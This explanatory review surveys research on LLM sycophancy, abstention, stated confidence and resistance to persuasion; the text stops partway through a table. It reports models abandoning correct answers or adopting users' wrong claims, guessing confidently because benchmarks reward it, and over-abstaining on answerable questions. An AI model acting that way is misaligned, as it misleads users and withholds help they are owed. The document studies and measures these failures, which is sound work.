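When a model changes its reply after an objection, its internal estimate of the right answer should also change if the objection was persuasive, but some sign of the right answer should remain if the model was only agreeing with the user.

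Wang and colleagues looked for such a sign by reading off which option Llama-3.1-8B would choose if its computation stopped after each of its 32 layers. When the user gave no opinion, the model came to prefer the right answer in the middle and later layers. When the user gave a wrong opinion, the model never strongly preferred the right answer, and it began to favor the user's option at around layer 19. When the researchers copied the internal state from a run without the opinion into a run with it, agreement with the user fell by 36%. But they copied it at layer 32, where the state is very close to the answer itself, so the result is weak evidence of where the change begins.

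Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that a model can become more sycophantic without getting worse at judging whether statements are true. The study examined attention heads, the components that carry information between words, in twelve open models. Many of the heads that responded most to whether a statement was true also responded most to whether a user's opinion was right. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off these shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The shared heads had apparently been helping the model resist the user.

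These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues measured whether the model favoured the right option, while Pandey measured whether the model contained a signal that the user's claim was false. A model can contain a signal that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without favouring Canberra. Pandey's result is evidence against the idea that the model has simply been persuaded, but the signal's survival doesn't prove that the model's overall estimate was unaffected.

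A remedy would be easier to design if wrongful agreement were separate from other kinds of agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with wrong claims, agreement with right claims, and praise. The tests used questions the models could answer, such as 18 − 12, and added a claim from the user. In Qwen3-30B, the internal patterns for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers and nearly unrelated by layer 25. Strengthening the pattern for wrongful agreement changed how often it occurred by 16.6 points on average, while the other two behaviours changed by about one point at most. Praise had a separate pattern throughout, so training a model to praise users less need not make it less likely to accept their wrong claims.

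Some models may also represent agreement about facts separately from agreement about opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B represents the two in much the same way, while Llama-3.1-8B represents them more distinctly.

### Why stubbornness leaves accuracy unchanged

Lee tried to stop Qwen3-4B from caving by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The pattern was the difference in that activity between cases where the model had kept a right answer and cases where it had abandoned one, and Lee added it from the challenge onward. The cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change.

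The arithmetic explains why. Suppose the model starts with 660 right answers out of 1,000, about its accuracy in Lee's main experiment:

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 660 | 660 |
| Right answers lost | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 47 | 5 |
| Right at the end | 667 | 665 |

The losses and corrections had almost cancelled out, so removing nearly all of both barely changed accuracy. A model that never changes its answers keeps the accuracy it started with. This would be a large improvement for a model that does badly when challenged, such as GPT-5.2 in Saadat and Nemzer's test, but the user would get the same benefit by not challenging it.

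To do better than that, a remedy has to treat right and wrong answers differently. Lee tried applying the steering only where a separate predictor judged the first answer to be right, which raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9 points, so the method was limited by the difficulty of telling which answers were right. The actual predictor was fairly good, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time.

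Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate good agreement from bad, while Lee couldn't separate correcting from caving, because the Vennemeyer study's main tests used only questions the model could answer. A model that can work out 18 − 12 doesn't have to change its answer to agree with a user who says it is 6. Correcting a mistake is harder because the model has to abandon an answer it had taken to be right, and its internal activity may contain no sign that the answer is wrong.

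The length of the reply may matter too. Lee trained a probe on wrong answers to distinguish those the model later corrected from those it kept, then tested it on right answers. When a length cap cut replies short, the probe helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When the model could finish its replies, the probe did not improve predictions based on the model's initial confidence. Abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones thus seem to share a general readiness to change when the model has little room to reason, but to become distinct when it has more. Lee steered Qwen3-4B without letting it reason, so steering might be more selective with full replies.

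### Instructions

Telling a model not to give way is much easier than steering it, but the results are no better. Lee gave Qwen3-4B a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it not to change its answer without a reason. The cave rate went from 7.9% to 7.3% and the correction rate from 13.4% to 14.2%, neither a measurable change. Lee tested only one wording, on one small model with short replies.

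Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, ran a much larger test with 12,165 yes/no questions drawn from Chinese web searches. The user stated a right or wrong belief along with the question, rather than in a follow-up. The instruction was not to accommodate the user's view unless it was factually true. The table gives the percentage of right answers with reasoning switched on.

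| Model | No belief stated | User wrong | User wrong, with instruction | User right | User right, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 61.3 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 63.9 | 57.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 62.8 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

The instruction raised Qwen's score by 7.2 points when the user was wrong but lowered it by 6.6 points when the user was right. With it, Qwen's accuracy hardly depended on what the user believed. The overall gain would be only 0.3 points if users were right half the time, and the overall score would fall if they were right more than about 52% of the time.

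The instruction told the models not to accommodate the user and to answer "Uncertain" when they were not confident enough. It lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek and Doubao whether the user was right or wrong, and the models answered "Uncertain" more often. When the user was wrong, DeepSeek's wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 22.8%, but its "Uncertain" answers rose from 18.3% to 25.6%. Because the instruction combined both requests, the test can't separate their effects.

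Users can also remove some of the pressure to agree. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, so asking without a stored profile may help a little. Attributing a doubtful answer to someone else may help too, since models agreed less with "they believe" than with "I believe". But Wang and colleagues supplied only wrong opinions, so a model might discount a right answer just as much when the user attributes it to someone else.

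### Training

Developers have an advantage that Lee's predictor lacked, because during training they can use questions with known answers and reward a model for keeping its answer only when it is right. The survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to resist persuasion when their answers were right, and that these models abandoned fewer right answers when questioned. After training, a model still has to recognise which of its answers are right without being given the correct ones, but it can learn from many training examples which signs to use.

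Later training can also greatly reduce sycophancy. Pandey found that Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, was sycophantic about a tenth as often. Pandey's own preference training against sycophancy cut it by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in a version of Gemma-2-2B. The internal signal that the user was wrong remained in each case, so the training seems to have changed how the models used it. But the models could also agree with fewer wrong claims because they became less likely to change their answers at all, even when the user is right.

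## Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

A user can ask a model to withhold uncertain answers by writing "If you don't know, just say so," but this can fail completely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

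### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and a blank is worth zero, so the student should always guess. Most benchmarks that developers use to compare models are scored the same way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable reply that contains false statements. If two models know the same things but only one guesses when unsure, that model will score higher.

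Some guessing starts in pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could teach it to abstain when asked about those birthdays, but developers trying to raise benchmark scores have little reason to do so.

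This argument depends on scoring changing what models do, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it does in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained three small and mid-sized models under two scoring schemes. One gave a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, as in the exam, while the other deducted points for wrong answers. They then tested the models on two sets of factual questions, using a score that penalised errors and gave zero for never answering. The models trained with a penalty did better in all six comparisons. Qwen3-14B, for example, averaged −0.13 points per trivia question after exam-style training and +0.03 after training with a penalty. It is much harder to test whether public benchmarks have the same effect on commercial models.

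### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns g points, a wrong answer loses d points and abstaining earns s points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its answer is worth pg − (1 − p)d on average. Answering beats abstaining when that is more than s, which means when

p > (s + d) / (g + d).

If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining +0.4, the threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%. At 80% confidence, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, which is more than the 0.4 for abstaining. At 60% confidence, it scores only 0.2 on average. In the exam, d and s are both zero, so the threshold is zero too.

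Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in every benchmark question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. That penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At 75% it should be 3, but their paper prints 2, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile whenever the model's confidence is above 67%.

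The rule works only if the model has a usable estimate of p and acts on it. The next section covers how good such estimates are, but acting on them is a separate problem.

### A test that asks for the guess anyway

When a model says "I don't know", an ordinary test can't show whether it would have answered correctly. So in *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test in two stages. The model could first answer or abstain. If it abstained, they made it give its best guess and graded that too.

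The questions came from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, many about obscure people and works, all of which have a known answer. One prompt simply asked the question. Another told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. The third, I-CALM, asked the model to state its confidence, announced the payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, and added five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The published rates give these counts per 1,000 questions:

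| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini | Say if uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Question only | 555 | 444 | 1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Say if uncertain | 475 | 229 | 296 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 479 | 227 | 294 |
| Llama-3-8B | Question only | 305 | 658 | 37 |
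| Llama-3-8B | Say if uncertain | 2 | 0 | 998 |
| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 217 | 230 | 553 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini gave 453 fewer wrong answers and 227 fewer right ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good. Gemini's coverage fell only to 70%, with 215 fewer wrong answers and 80 fewer right ones, while Llama answered almost no questions.

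Yet Llama had the lowest false-answer rate in the whole comparison, about 12%. That rate alone doesn't show that Llama was the most reliable of the three. The forced guesses allow two better measures. Error capture is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld, and retention is the share of would-be right answers that it still gave. GPT-5 mini captured 88% of its errors and retained 47% of its right answers. Gemini captured 47% and retained 84%. Llama captured essentially all of its errors but retained 0.6% of its right answers.

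If a model abstains at random, the share of its wrong answers that it withholds and the share of its right answers that it keeps add up to 100%. At a 70% abstention rate, for example, the shares would be 70% and 30%. Any excess over 100% therefore measures how well the model chose which answers to withhold. The excess was 34.5 points for GPT-5 mini, 30.6 for Gemini and 0.6 for Llama. GPT-5 mini and Gemini chose about equally well, and differed mainly in how much they withheld.

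GPT-5 mini would have answered correctly on about 255 of the 710 questions where it abstained. Someone who gets "I don't know" and asks for a best guess anyway would therefore get a right answer roughly 36% of the time, at least on questions like these. That may be accurate enough for someone who can look the guess up, but far too unreliable otherwise.

### Did the announced payoffs work?

All three models were better at selecting which answers to withhold with I-CALM than with the plain instruction. The excess rose to 44 points for GPT-5 mini, 38 for Gemini and 49 for Llama. I-CALM made Llama usable, whereas the plain instruction had left it silent. Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method, which withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence until the share of questions answered matches I-CALM's. They report an average improvement of 28.7%, but I-CALM's results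 were 78% better for Llama, 16% better for Gemini and 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

I-CALM did rather badly under its own scoring rule. A model that never answered would score 400 points per 1,000 questions. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini would score about 338, Gemini 370 and Llama 208. They fall short because answering is expected to score more than abstaining only above 70% confidence, and the answers they gave were right just 65%, 68% and 49% of the time. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini would have scored 446. This doesn't contradict the results of Zong and colleagues, who were trying to improve which answers a model withholds, but it suggests that the models weren't using the point values to decide when to answer.

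They tested this more directly by changing the scoring for GPT-5 mini, apparently in a version of the prompt without the five principles. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%, but error capture barely changed, going from 48% to 47%. When the reward for abstaining was raised from 0.4 points to 40, error capture rose to 78% and retention fell from 90% to 68%. The model still answered around 43% of the questions, even though abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1.

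Each part of I-CALM contributed. Removing the payoffs raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and its false-answer rate from 36% to 43%. Removing the principles raised them to 68% and 42%. Removing the request for a stated confidence lowered coverage to 25%, and the model withheld many more right answers.

### Permission, points or a percentage

Moon compared different wordings on the same 500 factual questions, using four small open models at three stages of post-training each, or twelve versions in total. Every wording in the table below that mentions a threshold or points implies a threshold of 75%.

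| Added to the question | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Abstain below 75%; abstaining counts as 75% correct | 20% |
| Mistakes cost 3 points, right answers earn 1, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Below 75%, say "I don't know"; it earns 0.75 points, a mistake earns 0 | 35% |
| If you do not know the answer, say "I don't know" (no threshold) | 55% |
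| The 20% wording, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

A model that followed the threshold would abstain equally often however the threshold was worded. These models' abstention rates ranged from 10% to 91%, and simply permitting them to say "I don't know" had more effect than most of the numerical thresholds.

A lot of abstention was appropriate for models that got only 35–61% of the questions right when forced to answer, but the 91% had little to do with the threshold in the prompt. When Moon raised the threshold from 50% to 90% and kept the "I abstain" line, abstention fell by 0.8 points. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points, so the models answered more often under the stricter threshold. Moon even stated the probability that the model's answer was right, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1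 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037.

Larger models respond more to the invitation to abstain, though they also depart from the rule. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose one. The team then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o then got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Abstaining at random at that rate would have left about 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, so GPT-4o chose which questions to skip only a little better than chance.

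In the final phase, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to silently rate its confidence from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above a threshold, and otherwise abstain by choosing the fifth option. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more and its remaining answers became more accurate, but it was far too cautious. According to a model they fitted to its choices, GPT-4o abstained half the time when it was 80% confident and the threshold was only 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. Even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at that threshold it should have answered every question.

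Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem. Under the same prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34% above that. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the team used the one that made it abstain on every question. So Gemma could follow some kind of threshold, but the team had to search through paraphrases to find a prompt that made it do so. An ordinary user would have seen Gemma rarely abstain under the first prompt and concluded that it was confident in its answers.

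The difference between Moon's results and GPT-4o's may come from model size, the numbered option for abstaining, or the instruction to rate confidence first. The problem seems to persist in the newest models. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Moon reports that it includes a test of four leading models, which abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than if they had never answered.

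### Errors the model does not doubt

Inviting a model to abstain doesn't give it new knowledge. Counting forced guesses, GPT-5 mini answered between about 45% and 48% of the PopQA questions correctly under each of the three prompts. The prompts mainly changed which answers the user saw. For the same reason, the option to abstain corrected none of the persistent errors in Tran's trivia experiment.

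The invitation also depends on the model having some doubt to express. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two open models each factual question in about ten wordings and sorted the questions the models got wrong into three groups. In the first, some rewording or change of settings produced the right answer. In the second, the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once. In the third, it was wrong every time without expressing doubt. The third group made up 36% of the errors when the instructions only asked for an answer. When the researchers added a version of the instructions with "If uncertain, say: I don't know", the third group shrank to 4% and the second grew from 2% to 32%.

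That is a large change, but it overstates the effect of a single invitation. A question left the third group if the model expressed doubt in response to any of the wordings, while a real user asks once, in one wording. The first group stayed at 62–64%, but this is weak evidence either way, because a question stayed in that group once any version of it had produced the right answer, even if the model said "I don't know" when invited to.

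The few errors that remained after the invitation were also harder to catch by other means. Kim and colleagues ran seven automatic error detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. On average, these missed 34% of the third group before the invitation and 50% of what remained of it afterwards, although results varied greatly between detectors. If a model has been told it may say "I don't know" and answers anyway, its answer is more likely to be right, but the remaining mistakes show fewer signs of uncertainty.

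Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model notices that none of the options is right. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. In one condition the options included the right answer, and in the other the researchers had removed it.

When the right answer was present, the two ChatGPT 5.6 models abstained on 0.2% of questions or fewer, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36–48% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, about 5 on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two of the eight models. Each model seems to have had its own usual rate of abstention, which changed little when abstaining became the only correct response. A user who switches chatbots may therefore see many more refusals, or almost none,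 even if the new chatbot is no better or worse at recognising questions it can't answer.

### Training a model to abstain

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes training a model to mark the answers it doesn't know. The researchers had Llama 3.2-3B answer each training question five times and counted the right answers. They trained it more heavily on the questions it had mostly got right. If it had failed all five times, they trained it to give the correct answer followed by a tag that means "I don't know". The trained model still answers every question, but it marks some answers as doubtful.

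The published rates imply these results per 1,000 test questions in medicine and general science:

| | Medicine (MedQA) | Science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no tag | 145 | 603 |
| Right, tagged | 40 | 23 |
| Wrong, tagged | 414 | 84 |
| Wrong, no tag | 401 | 290 |

On the medical questions, 91% of the tags were on wrong answers, but random tags would have reached about 81.5%, because that share of all the answers was wrong. The tags caught about half of the errors, and 73% of the untagged answers were still wrong. On the science questions, the model rarely tagged a right answer, but it caught only 22% of its errors. An earlier training method did worse. It tagged 75% of the right medical answers, and its tags were hardly more accurate than random ones. This is a very small model, and a larger one would know much more medicine. But on any subject where the larger model is usually wrong,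 random tags would also fall mostly on wrong answers.

Terven and colleagues compared two approaches using Qwen3-14B. In the first, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, which generates several replies to each question and strengthens the ones that score well. In the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to withhold answers that seemed too likely to be wrong. They tested both on trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which they had used in the reinforcement learning. Averaged over the two thresholds, the original model, given the threshold in its prompt, produced 453 right and 341 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The best of four reinforcement-learning recipes produced 215 right and 61 wrong. The selector produced more right answers (264) and fewer wrong ones (45) than that recipe.

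Reinforcement learning has a particular difficulty here because the training method scores each reply against the other replies to the same question. If all eight replies attempt an answer, they all receive the same penalty for answering, and it cancels out in the comparison. The model then learns which answer is better, but it learns nothing about whether to answer at all unless some of the eight replies say "I don't know". Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results. The differences between their recipes varied so much across three repetitions that they couldn't establish which recipe was best.

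Terven and colleagues had trained the selector on one collection of trivia, and its advantage shrank when they applied it to another. It let through 95 answers per 1,000, of which 41 were wrong. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, that is worse than never answering. A company that trained a selector on general knowledge and then used it on, say, engineering questions could have the same problem.

Moon tried to train a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it hadn't seen in training. A second version, trained on examples at four thresholds, answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 75%, the first version answered 1% of questions, but when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both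 versions answered more than 90%. A user who asked such a model to be brief would switch off nearly all of its abstention and couldn't tell from the short, confident answers that this had happened.

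## Asking how confident the model is

A model with a usable estimate of its chance of being right can decline to answer when that estimate is below some threshold. Users can also ask for the estimate, "How likely is it that you're right, from 0 to 100?" Unlike "Are you sure?", this question doesn't invite the model to change its answer, and it lets the user, rather than the model, decide how much risk is acceptable.

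### Stated confidence and word probability

A model writes "90%" the way it writes everything else, by computing a probability for each possible next token and choosing one. The 90% need not match the probability the model gave to the answer itself. For example, on a question with options A to D, a model might give B a 60% probability of being the next token (its word probability) but still write that it is 90% sure. Researchers can read word probabilities from open models and some commercial ones, but chatbot users normally see only the stated figure.

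Word probability, too, is an imperfect measure of the model's confidence. If the right answer is George Washington, "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability between them, so each looks less likely than it should. Step-by-step reasoning inflates the probability instead, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it is almost certain to write C next, however bad the reasoning was. In Tran's trivia experiment, the probability of an answer's words rose on average when the user just asked for the answer again.

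A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the probability it assigns to its answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models medical questions with the correct option removed. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, but the letters it chose had an average probability of 28%, barely above the 25% that would indicate no preference. GPT-4o's two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but it responded correctly to only 38% of these questions, so the two measures can agree without either being accurate.

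The timing of the question also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a confidence figure given before any reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while one given afterwards estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. Asking in a follow-up produces the later estimate, which can draw on more information.

### From 2022 to current models

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to the options were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

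For open-ended questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "True" helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially if the model first saw several of its other attempts. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question at all. This ability carried over partly from trivia to mathematics and code, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

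Most of the models Kadavath and colleagues tested had no chat training, and the confidence figures came from inside the models rather than from their written answers. The results are therefore narrower than the paper's title may suggest, and they don't show that a chatbot that says "I'm 90% sure" is right 90% of the time.

Michael and colleagues compared the stated confidence of eleven models with their accuracy, including reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic problems but underconfident on easier science questions.

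One of the six sets shows this pattern especially clearly. The models had to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and say how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the actual age. The true probabilities came from official US life tables. For a margin of one year either side, the models stated 34% on average when the true probability was 10%. For twenty years either side, they stated 81% when it was 92%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but not by enough, so it was too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

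The five reasoning models did much better on this task, where they gave an average probability of 53.5% against a true 54.2%. The other six gave an average of 66.5% against a true 52.8%. But a model that has learned the life tables can calculate these probabilities, which is a different skill from detecting a flaw in its own derivation.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. In the easier version of the test, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated in that version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success at command-line tasks before starting. All were overconfident, by 13 to 38 percentage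 points on one set of tasks and by 15 to 41 on a harder one.

Training a model to get more answers right doesn't by itself make its stated confidence more accurate. If the reward depends only on the answer, a right answer gets the same reward whether the model calls it 55% or 99% likely. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence figures models stated for code answers clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after some kinds of training aimed at calibration.

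### The Brier score

The Brier score takes the gap between each stated probability, p, and what happened, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It squares the gaps and averages them:

Brier score = average of (p − y)².

Lower is better. Here are three models that each give five answers, four of them right:

| Stated confidence | Each right answer adds | The wrong answer adds | Brier score |
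|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on right answers, 30% on the wrong one | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.026 |
| 80% every time | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| 95% every time | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.183 |

The first model is slightly miscalibrated but by far the most useful. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a user find the mistake. The third is overconfident and does worse.

Suppose a model's real chance of being right is q. If it states p, its expected score is

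q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first part depends on the model's stated confidence, and it is zero when p equals q. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guesses at random and always says 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to 0.117 with the standard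 amount, and more reasoning brought no further gain (0.121).

A model can get a low Brier score through accuracy alone, so the score needs a baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its confidence figures did carry information about which answers were right. However, the mix of questions made this fairly easy, because a model can score well by being confident about arithmetic and doubtful about questions on kiosks. Most users don't ask such a mixture, and have the harder problem of telling a correct calculation from an incorrect one.

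### Why a model should say 100 under a simpler rule

The certainty robustness benchmark, whose "Are you sure?" results appeared earlier, also includes a confidence test. After each first answer, Saadat and Nemzer asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. The model gained that many points if the answer was right and lost that many if it was wrong.

This seems fair, but it isn't a proper rule. If the chance of being right is q, a stated figure of x earns

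qx − (1 − q)x = (2q − 1)x

on average. Whenever q is above 50%, a higher x earns more, so the best reply is always 100. A model that is 60% sure expects 12 points if it honestly says 60 and 20 points if it says 100. Below 50%, the best reply is always the lowest number on the scale.

The table compares each model's score with what it would have earned by saying 100 on all 200 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Always saying 100 | Actual score |
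|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 31 | 13,800 | 13,795 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6,600 | 8,543 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 69 | 6,200 | 7,876 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 127 | −5,400 | −1,785 |

Gemini's score of 13,795, the highest of the four, doesn't show whether it gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, though Saadat and Nemzer take it as a sign that it did. Gemini would have earned exactly that score by giving a confidence of 95 on one right answer and 100 on everything else, including all 31 mistakes. It would also have earned about that much by averaging 95 on right answers and 73 on wrong ones, which would be quite informative. The individual confidence figures could distinguish these two cases, and Saadat and Nemzer describe their data as public.

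The lower scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude are better evidence. To beat the score for always stating 100, a model must reduce its stated confidence by a larger total on wrong answers than on right ones. Both models did this with only about half as many wrong answers as right ones, so GPT-5.2's average confidence must have been at least 29 points lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and Claude's at least 24 points lower.

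Saadat and Nemzer also interpret Llama's negative score as systematic overconfidence, but the scoring rule penalizes any model that is usually wrong, even if its confidence ratings are accurate. Llama got 36.5% of the questions right. A model with the same accuracy that gave 36.5 as its confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score −1,971, which is worse than Llama's score.

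Asking GPT-5.2 to state its confidence as a number seems safer than asking "Are you sure?", which led it to abandon more than half of its right answers. Its stated confidence helped indicate which answers were wrong, but the benchmark did not test whether the model would keep its answers after giving the number.

### Asking for confidence during a dispute

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether asking a model for its confidence helps it withstand an argument. They concluded that the request mostly made the model easier to sway, even though people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly.

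The researchers used 1,236 yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a text was hateful, keeping only questions for which GPT-4o gave its answer word a probability of at least 95%. They then gave six models up to four rounds of arguments for the wrong answer. The arguments used repetition, invented evidence, claimed credentials or emotional appeals, and some versions added tactics such as politeness, statistics or an instruction to have low self-esteem. After each round, they asked a separate yes/no question to check whether the model had changed its answer. In a second run, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer.

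When the researchers asked the models for their confidence, resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, averaged over the tactics. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell under every tactic in every subject. Among answers that eventually changed, confidence averaged 4.2 out of 5 at first and declined round by round before the switch. Answers with lower initial confidence also tended to change sooner.

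The effect is much less clear on the medical questions, which are the closest to a technical dispute. The table shows resistance to the arguments without the extra tactics.

| Model | Without asking for confidence | Asking for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 25.1% |
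| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.2% | 9.8% |

Three models resisted less and three resisted more. Some of the largest falls came from the hate-speech questions, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, and from prompts that assigned the model a trait such as low confirmation bias. A user who disputes a calculation is neither asking about hate speech nor assigning the model a trait.

The measure is also flawed. The published formula defines resistance as the share of all questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so a question it got wrong from the start counts as resisted. If asking for confidence changes the first answers, it can change the score without affecting how the model responds to persuasion.

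Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they told the models to keep correct answers even when faced with persuasive arguments. In the other, they trained each model further on 400 cases in which it had given way. Each cell in the table gives resistance to persuasion when the model wasn't asked for its confidence, then when it was.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Further training |
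|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1%, 46.0% | 95.0%, 90.3% | 98.6%, 98.7% |
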